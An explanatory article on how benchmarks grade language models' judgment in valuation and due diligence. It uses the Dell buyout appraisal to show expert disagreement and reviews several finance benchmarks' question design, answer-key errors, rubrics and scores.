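# Evaluating AI judgment in finance and due diligence when the right answer is disputed

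## Why financial judgments are hard to mark right or wrong

Financial judgment means deciding questions that the documents alone do not settle, such as which forecast to believe, how much risk to accept, and whether to recommend a purchase at the offered price. Language models now do some of this work when they value companies, review the documents for a proposed deal, and draft investment advice. Several benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method) are intended to measure how well they do it.

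Financial judgments are hard to score when competent people disagree, as they often do in valuation. Two analysts can read the same documents, make no arithmetic errors, and value the same company at figures that differ by half or more. The eventual outcome is only a limited guide to who judged well, because a purchase can pay off or fail whether it was careful or reckless.

### One acquisition, from first offer to signing

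The 2013 buyout of the computer maker Dell shows where the choices arise. It led to a Delaware court case, *In re: Appraisal of Dell Inc.*, in which Vice Chancellor Laster (2016) set out most of the numbers the parties had used.

In the summer of 2012, Michael Dell owned about 16% of Dell, the company he founded, and began to consider buying the rest with a private equity firm, an investor that buys whole companies. Such firms usually borrow much of the price, which makes the purchase a leveraged buyout. The board appointed a committee of four independent directors to negotiate for the other stockholders, and the committee hired the bank JPMorgan as its adviser.

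Dell's filings, the reports that a listed company must submit to a regulator (such as the annual 10-K in the United States), were already public. Buyers want more information than filings contain, so they carry out due diligence, the investigation that a buyer, lender or investor makes before committing money. In September, two private equity firms, Silver Lake and KKR, signed confidentiality agreements and entered Dell's online data room, the collection of documents that a seller opens to a party investigating a deal. It included the "September Case", a forecast by Dell's management.

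On October 23 KKR proposed $12.00 to $13.00 a share and Silver Lake proposed $11.22 to $12.16. The shares closed that day at $9.35. In December KKR dropped out, and a third firm, TPG, looked at the data room and declined to bid. The committee had asked the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) for an independent forecast, which contained more than 1,100 assumptions. The committee turned down $12.70, $12.90, $13.25 and $13.50 from Silver Lake, then signed a deal at $13.65 in February 2013.

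Dell had about 1.765 billion shares, so a price of $13.65 each comes to $24.1 billion. Whoever buys the shares also takes over the company's debt and gets its cash, so the price of the business, called enterprise value, is the value of the shares plus net debt (debt minus cash). At closing Dell had $11.0 billion in cash and $5.1 billion in debt. After adding back the costs of the deal, it held $6.2 billion more cash than debt, which puts the enterprise value at roughly $17.9 billion.

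Buyers often compare that figure with EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization), a rough measure of what the business earns regardless of how it is financed. People adjust EBITDA freely. If a company has EBITDA of $100 million after spending $15 million on closing a plant, the seller will argue that the closure was a one-off and that the true figure is $115 million. At five times EBITDA, accepting that adjustment raises the price by $75 million.

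### Facts, calculations and judgments

A test based on the Dell deal could include the question "By how much did revenue fall in the third quarter, compared with a year earlier?" The answer is 11%, which any careful reader will find in the company's results.

The question "What premium did the buyers pay over the market price?" calls for a calculation under a convention, and it has one answer only once the asker has specified which market price to use. The buyers had raised their price slightly before the vote, to about $13.88 including a special dividend. In the filing that asked stockholders to approve the deal, the committee gave three premiums for that price, all correct: 44% over the closing price just before an analyst first named Dell as a buyout target, 28% over the last price before the press leaked the talks, and 39% over the average for the ninety days before the leak.

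Whether the committee should accept $13.65 a share is a matter of judgment. One way to decide is a discounted cash flow analysis (DCF), which forecasts the cash a business will produce each year and reduces each amount to account for delay and risk. JPMorgan ran several in February 2013. Using management's September Case, it got $15.50 to $21.75 a share, which makes the offer look far too low. Using BCG's most cautious forecast, it got $10.50 to $14.25, which makes the offer look generous. The bank's arithmetic was the same in both cases, so the answer depends on which forecast is more credible.

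### What can serve as the truth

A test author has to mark an answer against the document, expert opinion, or what happened later.

Documents are the safest source for plain facts, but experts can still disagree about how a reported figure affects a company's value, as they did over Dell's cash. Some stockholders thought the buyout price was too low and asked the court to set a fair value for their shares, a procedure known as appraisal. Each side hired a finance scholar. Bradford Cornell, for the stockholders, treated all $6.2 billion of net cash as surplus and added it to the value of the business. Glenn Hubbard, for the company, subtracted $3 billion that Dell needed for daily operations, $2 billion that it could not freely use, $2.24 billion for deferred taxes and about $3 billion for tax positions that the authorities might reject. His deductions turned the surplus into a shortfall of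 about $4.1 billion, a difference of about $5.80 a share. Laster, the judge, accepted some of the deductions and arrived at a surplus of about $1.3 billion. A test writer who treats net cash as simple arithmetic will mark at least two of the three wrong, even though none of them misread the balance sheet.

Documents can also leave out things their writers know. Dell announced a plan to cut costs by $2 billion when management had identified $3.3 billion in savings, and it did not disclose the rest so that it would have a cushion.

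Marking a financial judgment by its later outcome still requires someone to choose when to check. In the first fiscal year after Dell's 2013 buyout agreement was signed, the company's operating income was more than 36% below the forecast that BCG considered most reasonable. On that evidence, the firms that walked away were right. But in 2018 Dell returned to the stock market through a $23.9 billion stock swap, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse that the pessimists feared. Stockholders then sued over the terms of the swap, and the company settled for $1 billion (Claims Journal, *Dell Reaches $1 Billion Settlement over Disputed 2018 Stock Swap*, 2022). The result also depended on what the owners did in those five years, which nobody involved in the deal in 2013 could have learned from the data room.

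A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a judgment was good. Making a loan with a 5% chance of default can be sound at the right interest rate, even though about one in twenty such loans will default. People who know the outcome also tend to think they would have predicted it.

That leaves expert opinion, which most benchmarks will have to use to grade judgments. How far they can rely on it depends on how much the experts agree.

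### How far competent people differ

In *Noise* (2016), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe a "noise audit" that measured how consistently professionals at two unnamed financial services organizations judged the same cases. Managers wrote realistic case files. About 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other then spent half a day putting a dollar amount on two to four cases each, without knowing that the study was about consistency. For every pair of people who had judged the same case, the researchers divided the difference between the two amounts by their average. For example, amounts of $600 and $1,000 differ by $400 and average $800, which gives 50%.

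Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the average was 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. Experience made little difference, with averages of 46% and 62% among people with at least five years in the job.

Underwriters at one insurer also differed by a median of 55% when pricing identical policies, and claims adjusters differed by 43%, according to *How noisy is your company* in strategy+business, which draws on a later book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. If two quotes average $10,000, a 55% gap means one is $7,250 and the other is $12,750.

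A noise audit measures how much professionals' estimates of the same case differ. It doesn't need a right answer, so it is very useful in a field without agreed answers. However, the index does not distinguish a careless estimate from a defensible minority view, and ten cases at two firms is a small sample. Still, a benchmark that treats one professional's figure as the correct answer and accepts anything within 10% of it would probably fail many of that professional's own colleagues.

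Half a day may have been too short. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams of researchers ten weeks to test the same six hypotheses on the same 720 million records of trades in European share-index futures. One hypothesis was that the market's efficiency had not changed between 2002 and 2018. Each team chose its own measure of efficiency and reported an average yearly change.

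The median answer was a decline of 1.1% a year. The middle half of the teams' answers spanned 6.7 percentage points, the middle four-fifths spanned 27.3, and one team reported a rise of 74,491%. The teams also reported standard errors, which estimate the uncertainty from having only a sample of data. The median standard error was 2.5%, which would by itself spread the middle half of the answers over about 3.4 points. So the choice of method mattered at least as much as the uncertainty that researchers routinely report.

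Much of the variation in results arose because teams were, in effect, answering different questions. A market is efficient, roughly, if past price moves do not help predict the next one. A team can test this by comparing price moves over seconds with moves over minutes, or moves over days with moves over months. Teams that used short intervals tended to find that efficiency had declined, while some that used long intervals found that it had increased. The teams differed less when the hypothesis left them fewer choices, as with the share of trading that brokers did for clients. Menkveld and colleagues call such variation "erratic as opposed to erroneous", because no single way of analyzing the data is the right one.

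Teams with stronger publication records and more senior members agreed no more closely in the middle of the range, though they gave fewer extreme answers. Results did vary less among papers that outside reviewers rated higher. Four rounds, with written feedback after the first, cut the spread of the middle half of answers by 47%, which still left about half. Some of that convergence may have been deference, because the teams read the five top-rated papers and could in the end adopt results they could not produce themselves.

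Nobody in either study was paid to reach a particular number, but the experts in the Dell appraisal worked for opposing sides. Cornell valued a share at $28.61 and Hubbard at $12.68. Cornell's figure was 126% higher, a difference of about $28 billion for the whole company. Most of the gap came from the forecasts they used, but they also disagreed about tax, the return investors would demand, and the growth rate after the forecast period.

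That last item shows how much a modest-looking assumption can do. A common formula values all the cash beyond the forecast period as

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate).

Laster, the judge, settled on a discount rate of 9.46%. At that rate, each dollar of next year's cash flow is worth $11.82 with Cornell's growth rate of 1%, $13.40 with Hubbard's 2%, and $15.48 with 3%, which Laster thought might well be more appropriate. Cornell's choice lowered his own client's valuation, so the experts were not pushing every input one way. Laster kept the 2% and ran two forecasts that he thought realistic, which gave valuations of $16.43 and $18.81. He had no reason to prefer either, so he averaged them to get $17.62.

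The 126% gap should not be taken as typical of neutral experts, because lawyers choose witnesses whose views suit the client. In a review of earlier appraisals that Laster cites, the median expert for the company gave a value 16% below the deal price, and the median expert for the stockholders gave one 78% above it. But partisanship does not explain all of the variation. In October 2012 JPMorgan, advising one client, showed the committee values from $7.00 to $27.00 a share, depending on the method and the forecast.

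The courts also disagreed, so an author who wanted to use "the court's answer" as the reference would have had to choose which court's answer to use, and from what date. Laster had given no weight to the price the buyers paid. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed his decision and held that the deal price deserved "heavy, if not overriding, probative value" in these circumstances, according to the law firm Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dell's Merger Appraisal Price Bump* (2017). It declined to make this a general rule, and it left the trial judge free to take a different approach if he explained why. For one group of stockholders, the case then ended in a compromise, which the Delaware Court of Chancery approved in its *Order Approving Settlement* (2018).

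### Which disagreements more evidence would remove

Some of these disputes were about facts that somebody knew. Hubbard deducted $2 billion of cash that Dell could not freely use. A presentation to rating agencies later showed that the company had gained access to $0.8 billion of it before closing, and the deduction fell to $1.2 billion. A test author can prevent such disagreements by including the missing document in the file.

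Disagreements over method are harder to resolve. The two Delaware courts had the same trial record but disagreed about what a sale price proves. Another appraisal, before Chancellor McCormick, concerned Pivotal, a software company sold for $15 a share. Stockholders argued that the shares were worth $20, based on comparisons with similar companies and deals, while the company argued for $12.17, based mainly on a discounted cash flow (DCF) analysis. Another year of accounts would not have settled which method to trust.

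People also differ in how much risk they will take and at what price. Using the forecast BCG thought most reasonable, JPMorgan calculated that an investor who wanted a 20% annual return could pay $14.52 for a Dell share, while one who wanted 30% could pay only $13.13. Like Silver Lake, KKR and TPG had access to the data room, but they withdrew because they found the future of the PC business too uncertain. It is hard to point to an error by any of the three firms.

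Valuations can also differ because they serve different purposes. On October 9, 2012, JPMorgan used the September Case forecast to value Dell by DCF at $20 to $27 a share. In the same presentation, it used that forecast to estimate that a private equity firm seeking 20% to 25% a year would pay $11.75 to $13.00, or a little more if it refinanced the company later. The higher range is an estimate of what the business is worth to someone who keeps it, while the lower one is what a buyer using borrowed money can afford. If a model is asked what a share is worth, an answer in either range could be right.

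Test writers can specify the method, the required return and the purpose in the question, which reduces much of the dispute to calculation. But choosing a method and asking what the client needs are a large part of the skill, so a test that fixes every choice in advance may no longer measure judgment, even though it is easy to mark.

### The steps of an evaluation

Anyone who builds such a test, or judges one, has to take the following decisions, roughly in this order.

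1. Make the tasks, from public filings or from deal documents, and set an information date: the date after which the model, the author of the answer key and the grader may know nothing. For the Dell committee's decision that would be February 5, 2013.
2. Decide what counts as a sound judgment. It may be one reference answer, a range, or any conclusion with adequate reasons, and the choice should rest on how far qualified reviewers agree.
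3. Grade the work, usually with a rubric, a list of separate criteria. Many benchmarks use a model grader, a language model that marks another model's work, and someone has to check it. If the model under test is an agent, working through many steps with search, code and spreadsheets, the author must also decide whether to grade the steps or only the result.
4. Decide whether later events should count towards the score, and if so over what period and against what comparison.
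5. Keep hindsight out of the answer key and the grades. Even a careful judge can look ahead: Laster took some comfort from the fact that the average of his two forecasts matched cost savings that Dell reported six months after closing.
6. Look for leakage, any route by which the answer or the outcome reaches the model. A model whose training data run past May 2016 may simply remember $17.62. Authors can mask names and dates, restrict the model's tools, or run a live test on events that have not happened yet.
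7. Decide how far to rely on the model: which tasks it may do alone, which need a second reader, and how much a wrong answer would cost.

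## Building test questions from public company filings

Filings suit test authors because they are free, dated and subject to legal standards. The author has to choose a company and a filing, write the question, fix the period and the accounting definitions, and work out the reference answer, which the benchmark will treat as correct. A second expert then checks that answer. An error at any of these steps can make a competent answer look wrong.

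*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, avoided most disputes over the right answer by asking simple questions. It contains 10,231 questions about 40 US companies, each with an answer and supporting evidence. Islam and colleagues meant the questions to be clear-cut and to serve as a minimum standard, but models of the time did badly. One leading model, equipped to search the filings, gave a wrong answer or refused to answer on 81% of a 150-question sample.

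*Bad Genius* (2026) describes a public sample of test questions. A third ask for a figure or ratio from the accounts. Another third ask a standard analyst question about one company, such as whether it pays a dividend, and annotators wrote the rest for a particular company. Each question draws on one document, and *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports an average length of 143 pages. When *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) sorted the questions by difficulty, 53 needed only a single data point. Only nine asked for a calculation and then a view on whether the result was healthy. Another nine were unusable because their source documents were broken or missing, so question writers should keep a copy of every filing.

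### Choosing the filing and the question

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) is a later test based on the work analysts do. The researchers consulted people from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms and drew up nine types of task. The easiest was to look up a figure, such as Salesforce's revenue for one quarter. A hard one was to work out how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions if it borrowed up to twice its EBITDA. The experts wrote 537 questions and recorded the answer, source documents and steps for each. They focused on documents from 2024 or later, which most models had not seen in training.

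The mix of questions affects which model ranks first. Just over half of the 537 questions belong to types the benchmark rates as easy. When Bigeard and colleagues gave the nine types equal weight, OpenAI's o3 led with 46.8%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 45.9%. When they counted every question equally, Claude led by 52.0% to 51.4%. Both gaps are within the margin of error, so neither model was clearly better.

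Question writers for *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) could submit a question only if the in-house agent of Rogo, the company behind the benchmark, got it wrong, and so did at least one of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Reviewers also rejected questions that were hard only because they required many simple lookups.

This filter leaves room for models to improve, but the resulting scores overstate how often models fail at ordinary work. It also keeps faulty questions along with hard ones, because models "fail" questions that have unclear wording or wrong reference answers. The later review has to catch the faulty ones.

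### Fixing the period and the definition

Suppose a company has net debt of $450 million. Its EBITDA is $100 million as reported, or $135 million after management's adjustments, known as add-backs. The company's bank loan has a covenant, a condition that the borrower must keep, limiting net debt to 4.0 times EBITDA. The test author asks for the company's leverage (net debt divided by EBITDA) and whether it meets the covenant. The $35 million of add-backs might break down like this:

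| EBITDA used | $ million | Leverage | Within the 4.0 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 100 | 4.5 | No |
| Adding back $15 million of restructuring costs | 115 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Also adding back $12 million of pay in shares | 127 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Also adding $8 million of savings not yet made | 135 | 3.3 | Yes |

The company meets the covenant if EBITDA is at least $112.5 million, so compliance depends on whether at least $12.5 million of the add-backs count. An author who takes management's figure will put "3.3, complies" in the answer key. A model that answers "4.5, in breach" will score zero, although it read the same documents and divided correctly. A model that answers 3.3 would fail instead if the author had used reported EBITDA.

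The loan agreement settles this dispute because it defines EBITDA for the covenant, and listed companies often file such agreements. If the author names the agreement and the date in the question, the question tests whether the model can find and apply a contract term. If no agreement is available, the author can specify reported EBITDA, and the question only requires a division. The author can also ask the model to choose a measure and defend it, but then a single number can't be the answer key.

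Benchmarks differ in how many assumptions their questions state. Wang and colleagues told question writers to include every non-obvious assumption, so that any expert using a legitimate method would reach the same figure. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, the June 2026 edition of the Finance Agent Benchmark, requires each question to have one unambiguous answer but also to rely on industry conventions that the question does not spell out. Both rules can be met only where everyone in the industry follows the same convention.

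One of Vals AI's published test questions is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay a rebate to policyholders in fiscal 2025 or 2020. US insurers owe rebates when they spend less than a set share of premiums on medical care. According to the answer key, Centene owed none in either year. The model answered that Centene as a whole was above the threshold in both years, but that the rule applies plan by plan and some plans did owe money. It cited $87.5 million that a subsidiary had to pay to customers in Missouri in September 2025. It lost marks on both years and scored 60%. If the model described the Missouri payment correctly, the answer key is hard to defend on a plain reading of the question.

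Strict rules don't remove the problem entirely. One BigFinanceBench question is about Dayforce, a software company that reported adjusted EBIT (earnings before interest and tax) of $410.5 million for 2024. Under standard accounting rules, the figure was $104.1 million. Dayforce had added back $156.6 million of share-based pay, $120.0 million of amortization (the yearly charge for assets such as software) and $29.8 million of other items. The task is to work out how overstated the adjusted figure is if "capitalized software expense" is a real cost. Companies capitalize software by recording what they spent on it as an asset and charging that amount against profit over several years.

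The reference answer subtracts the $90.1 million that Dayforce spent on developing software that year, which gives $320.4 million. But the amortization that management added back included a yearly charge of $70.7 million for software capitalized earlier. An analyst who takes "expense" to mean that charge would get $339.8 million. The question also says "last year", and the rubric gives two points for working out that this means 2024, although the benchmark's rules forbid phrases such as "the latest quarter".

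### Deriving the answer and having it checked

After settling the question, the question writer works out the reference answer and decides how much of the working to mark. Bigeard and colleagues split each expert's answer into checks. For a question on the used-car seller Carvana, the checks covered gross profit per vehicle in 2019 ($2,852) and in 2024 ($7,196), the growth rate (20.3% a year), two reasons for the growth, and whether the response contradicted the expert's answer. They marked the content of the answer but not the intermediate calculations.

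Wang and colleagues mark the derivation too, meaning the chain of sources, definitions and calculations behind the final figure. One of their questions asks how fast the online-course company Udemy's recurring revenue from business customers would grow in a year. It tells the model to assume that all of these customers renew at the rate of the large ones, and that new customers add $25 million. The reference derivation is:

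- revenue kept from existing customers: $527.20 million × 97% = $511.38 million
- revenue a year later: $511.38 million + $25 million = $536.38 million
- growth: $9.18 million ÷ $527.20 million = 1.74%

The rubric has 32 points, ten of them for the final answer of 1.74%. Udemy's renewal rate across all business customers was 93%. A model that used that rate would find that revenue fell by 2.3% and would earn at most six points. A grader could trace the missed points to the renewal rate, whereas grading only the final answer would give a zero without showing where the model went wrong.

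Each criterion in the BigFinanceBench rubrics is a yes-or-no check on one fact, with an exact value and period, that a grader can apply without reading the other criteria. Rubric writers were to include a step only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would expect it in a perfect answer, but nobody tested that threshold on real experts. Given how far professionals differed in Kahneman's noise audit, few judgments about value or risk would meet it. BigFinanceBench accordingly excludes opinion questions, so it tests judgment mainly in the choice of sources, definitions and adjustments.

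The second expert should redo the calculation without relying on the author's number. For BigFinanceBench, 52 finance professionals wrote the items and a panel of 12 reviewed them, leaving substantive comments or edits on 81%. Reviewers also need a form that separates the possible faults. The form in *FinTradeBench* (2026) requires them to name any fatal flaw, such as the wrong period, an ambiguous question or an unsupported reference answer. For investment questions, the recommendation must be defensible and suitably qualified, but it need not be unique.

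Question writers have to decide what to do when the two experts still disagree. For *BizCompass*, a business benchmark of 14,855 questions, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) discarded any item on which reviewers were not unanimous after two rounds of discussion. This gives a cleaner answer key but removes the questions on which competent people differ. A question writer who wants to test judgment could instead move those items to a separate set and record each expert's answer and reasons.

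### What the scores measure

Version 2 of the Finance Agent Benchmark has 927 questions and weights its checks by severity. An answer that fails any check marked as a "dealbreaker" scores zero. Suppose the covenant question has four checks: leverage of 4.5 (a dealbreaker, weight 5), net debt of $450 million (weight 2), a statement of which EBITDA was used (weight 2) and the breach (weight 1). An answer that omits only which EBITDA was used scores 80%, while an answer of 3.3 scores zero. Vals AI also reports a stricter "all-pass" score, under which both answers get zero. Dealbreakers reflect how a manager would treat a wrong headline number, but they make a disputable key more harmful, because a model with a defensible alternative loses the whole question.

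Scores from different versions of the benchmark do not form a single trend. The best score on the original version was 46.8% in 2025, and by May 2026 the best on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* was 64.37%. In June, the best score fell to 57.86% on version 2 because Vals AI had added harder questions and tighter numerical tolerances along with the new scoring. For version 2.1, Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* for November 19, 2026 lists Claude Fable 5.2 first at 69.47%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon at 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.85%.

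The leading models' scores are so close that cost may matter more than rank. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $4.83 per question, while Inkling 2 Small, in sixth place with 67.54%, cost $0.18. There is no human score for comparison. In 2025 Bigeard and colleagues reported that experts took 16.8 minutes and cost $25.66 per question, against 3.1 minutes and $3.79 for o3, but did not report the experts' accuracy.

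BigFinanceBench has 928 questions, graded on 15,656 rubric criteria with a total of 36,241 points. Of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did best, each with 58.8% of the points. But Claude Opus 4.7 gave the right final answer on only 41.5% of the questions, and GPT-5.5 on only 44.3%. Across all ten models, the rubric score was on average 16 percentage points higher than final-answer accuracy, because many answers with a wrong final figure had part of the derivation right.

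The opposite case, a right final answer reached through a faulty derivation, is more dangerous for a user who sees only the number. Wang and colleagues do not report how often this happens, although anyone with the full data could count it from their marks. It may have happened with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave the right final answer more often than Gemini 3 Flash (34.9% against 26.2%) but earned fewer rubric points (40.7% against 43.0%). Pro may instead just have shown less of its working.

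The Finance Agent scores imply that, roughly, at least a fifth of the answers that earned any credit missed something. In June the best model scored about 58% with partial credit, and the strongest models answered about 46% of the questions perfectly. The other 12 points must have come from imperfect answers, and since each of those earns less than full credit, they made up more than 12% of all answers. This is not a rate of faulty derivations, because some of the imperfect answers will have left out a side point and others will have made a real error.

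BigFinanceBench shows where models' derivations go wrong. Once they had all the source and definition points, nine of the ten models earned between 84% and 88% of the calculation points. Most of the difference between models arose earlier, in finding the right figures and choosing the right definitions. Criteria that state a definition or method carry only 5.8% of the points, but a wrong definition usually loses the model calculation points as well.

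### Open-ended research questions

*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) moved further from questions with one answer. The benchmark, which the company Samaya AI released in August 2026, has 220 questions and 11,543 yes-or-no criteria, about 52 per question. One question is "Which publicly traded US firms have exposure to robotics?" The questions keep some of the vagueness of real requests, such as time frames that the model has to work out. The model must answer each question as of a given date, and none of the questions require a forecast.

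Samaya's own system came first with 56.0%. The best outside model, Claude Fable 5, scored 49.2% using the open-source tools from Finance Agent v2. On questions about finding investment candidates, no system scored above 33%.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts could give different and equally valid answers to such questions, and that an answer that happens to overlap with the rubric will score higher. They argue that this evens out over many questions. Averaging cancels random mismatches, but not a preference that the rubric writers share, and a system built at the same company may share it too. Samaya also kept about 4,300 more questions from the same pool, partly for internal development. Samaya's system may lead because it has better tools and data, but a buyer should want to see that lead repeated on someone else's test.

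A different benchmark, also called *FrontierFinance* (April 2026), consists of 25 long tasks in which an AI model builds financial models of companies. Anyone quoting a FrontierFinance score should say which one they mean.

### How faulty questions show up

Companies often restate earlier years' figures in later filings, so a question that names only the year can have two correct answers. Suppose a company reports revenue of $500 million for 2023 and then sells a division. Its next annual report gives revenue of $460 million for 2024 and restates 2023 as $430 million to exclude the division. Revenue fell by 8% or rose by 7%, depending on which filing supplies the 2023 figure. The usual sign of this problem is an answer marked wrong that exactly matches a figure in a later filing. Naming the filing as well as the year in the question removes the ambiguity.

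A question that names a fiscal year can be ambiguous, because a company whose financial year ends in March 2025 may call it fiscal 2024 or fiscal 2025. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked models for 500 specific figures and found that Claude did 5.6 percentage points worse on companies listed outside the US. They traced the gap to how companies name their fiscal years. Among companies with a December year-end, Claude did better on the non-US ones. When the period in a question is ambiguous, wrong answers tend to match the figure for a neighboring year or quarter. Kim and Huang used a model to write their questions and gave it a picture of each source table to show whether a column covered "three months ended" or "year ended".

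If several strong models agree on an answer that the answer key rejects, the question writer should recheck the key. Tang, E and colleagues (2025) rechecked four older finance datasets for *FinanceReasoning* and had to change between 10% and 30% of the items. In the worst, FinanceMath, 15 of the 200 answers were wrong and 45 questions were unclear. Such errors can hide real differences between models. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 led the simpler DeepSeek-V3 by 12.5 points on the original FinanceMath and by 24 on the corrected version. On another dataset, CodeFinQA, R1 moved from slightly behind V3 to slightly ahead. However, Tang and colleagues also changed the marking rules between the two runs, and CodeFinQA scores rose by more than 23 points although only 14% of the items had changed, so the corrections explain only part of the shift.

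**Questions that test search.** In Kim and Huang's test, Claude Opus 4.5 found 90.8% of the figures when it could query a financial database and 19.8% when it had only web search. With web search alone, it gave up on 55% of the questions, sometimes after the right figure had appeared in its results. Zhang and colleagues saw a smaller effect on research questions, where Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.0% with web search and 45.0% with the Finance Agent tools. Finding documents is part of an analyst's job, but a low score caused by failed searches is easy to mistake for poor judgment. A question writer can distinguish search failures from poor judgment by running each question twice, once with the tools alone and once with the right filings supplied.

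## Building tests from deal documents

A buyer's decision often depends on documents that never appear in public filings, such as customer contracts, shareholder agreements, draft forecasts and emails that contradict each other. Test writers can give a model these documents and ask it to decide which one to believe. Because the documents are confidential, most test writers either anonymize the documents from a real deal or invent a company and plant problems in its documents.

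### Real deals with the identities removed

Real data rooms are messy in ways that are hard to invent. In *Does It Tie Out?*, Colombo, Boudiaf and colleagues (2025) used four anonymized data rooms from startups raising money. They report that such rooms mix drafts with signed copies, that one PDF may hold an agreement and all its amendments, and that some documents refer to others that nobody uploaded.

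The task was to check each company's capitalization table, a spreadsheet showing who owns which shares and options, against the signed documents. Experienced lawyers had marked the discrepancies, which served as the reference answers. An agent using GPT-5.1 scored 29% on F1, which is high only when a system finds most of the real problems and raises few false alarms. It did badly on missing documents. To show that a board approval is missing, an agent has to search the whole data room, and a failed search looks the same as a missing document. A system from Equall, the company where Colombo and colleagues work, scored 85% after first building a structured history of every share issue and transfer.

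This kind of ground truth is limited to what those lawyers noticed. If a model catches an error they overlooked, the test counts it as a false alarm.

Real data rooms are also hard to get, so samples stay small. Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026) worked with a German law firm on *From Data Room to Report* and still had only two rooms for testing, with 76 and 73 documents. GPT-5.4 sorted the documents into 72 types and ranked the right type first for 98% of them in one room and 95% in the other. A human expert then checked 41 facts that GPT-5.4 and a smaller version had extracted, and all 41 were right. That is a good result, but a system with a 7% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 41 right. The lawyers handled the risk ratings and recommendations themselves, so neither result measures the AI's judgment.

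Removing identities makes it harder for a model to recall how the deal turned out, but it also removes evidence. A buyer who learns that 30% of sales go to one customer will want to know whether that customer is close to bankruptcy or belongs to a competitor, and can't find out if the documents only say "Customer A". Disguising the amounts can break the documents' logic. Suppose a company's rules require board approval for purchases above $10 million, and it made a $12 million purchase without approval. If the test's author multiplies every price by 0.7 but leaves the $10 million threshold unchanged, the purchase becomes $8.4 million and the violation disappears.

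Halluminate, a company that builds training and test environments for AI, used anonymized data from private transactions for its *Westworld Finance Diligence Bench* (August 2026). The benchmark has 88 problems that together cover a complete due diligence process for an acquisition. Practicing deal professionals wrote and reviewed every problem. Agents work in a simulated desktop environment, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Automatic checkers verify the results, and some of these are agents themselves while others are simple yes-or-no tests.

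### DeepFinance

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that also grades how an agent reached its result. It has 21 tasks built from anonymized real data. They cover valuation, due diligence, financial modeling and underwriting, which here means deciding on what terms to lend or invest. A human professional takes 27.1 hours on average to complete one task.

Each task has a request of about 240 words and a data room with an average of 19 files. The files include spreadsheets, contracts, emails and chat logs, and some of them conflict. The rubrics average 84 criteria in three groups. Output criteria check the calculations and conclusions, workflow criteria check whether the agent found and used the relevant evidence, and judgment criteria check whether the evidence supports the agent's assumptions and decisions. Halluminate also records an agent's steps,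 but according to Hahn and colleagues, it scores only the finished output.

Hahn and colleagues tested 22 model configurations ten times on each of 21 tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 57.6% of the criteria, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (54.8%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (54.6%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (54.3%). The differences among these four are within the margin of error, which is wide because there are so few tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 95% confidence interval runs from 49.5% to 66.2%. The costs differ much more clearly, at $6.73 per task for GPT-6 Astra and $1.17 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

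DeepFinance separates some models that score about the same on questions about filings. Inkling 2 Small came within two points of the leader on the November edition of the Finance Agent Benchmark, but on DeepFinance it scored 29.8%, about half the best score of 57.6%. DeepFinance has no human score, and a second banker might not meet every criterion either, so it is unclear how far the best model falls short of professional work.

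The agents' arithmetic was often right when their inputs were wrong. In a lending task, they correctly calculated how much a company could borrow, but started from the wrong earnings subtotal. In a task on drug royalties, they applied the payment caps and milestones correctly to a forecast that left out an entire sales channel. They also made little effort to reconcile conflicting accounts from a chief financial officer and an analyst.

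Early mistakes like these affect later calculations. A wrong earnings figure changes the valuation, the debt and the investor's return, and each of those may be graded on several criteria. Hahn and colleagues therefore warn against treating the number of failed criteria as the number of separate mistakes.

### The Corliss price

Hahn and colleagues published one of their tasks in detail. Pinecrest wants to acquire a company called Corliss, and Pinecrest's investment committee meets that afternoon. Declan, negotiating for the sellers, wants $50.5 million at completion (the day the money changes hands) and another $3 million later if two parts called Quarrie both go into production. The agent has 18 files and must say what price to put to the committee. The rubric has 136 criteria.

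The agent first has to establish Corliss's earnings. Once the records are reconciled, EBITDA for 2025 is $7.180 million. Pinecrest's pricing framework calls for "sustainable" EBITDA, which takes account of the customer programs that meet the framework's tests and comes to $7.520 million. The median multiple for similar companies is 8.735. An agent that picks the first figure and does everything else correctly undervalues the shares by $3 million:

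| $ million | Sustainable EBITDA | Reconciled EBITDA |
|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 7.520 | 7.180 |
| Enterprise value at 8.735 times | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Less net debt | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Less working capital adjustment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of the shares | 53.9 | 50.9 |

Pinecrest may pay no more than the shares are worth, and it must pay enough for one group of shareholders, the Hale group, to receive $18.5 million in cash at completion. The sale mandate lets the buyer choose the completion date. After the third anniversary of an earlier share issue, the proceeds are divided differently, and the minimum price falls from $52.058 million to $50.803 million. Pinecrest therefore saves $1.25 million by completing on April 1.

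Hahn and colleagues report that a frontier model missed a saving of this size in every attempt at an acquisition task, which is evidently the same task. In several attempts, the model found the buyer's right to choose the completion date but did not use it. Those attempts would have earned full marks on a question such as "Who chooses the completion date?"

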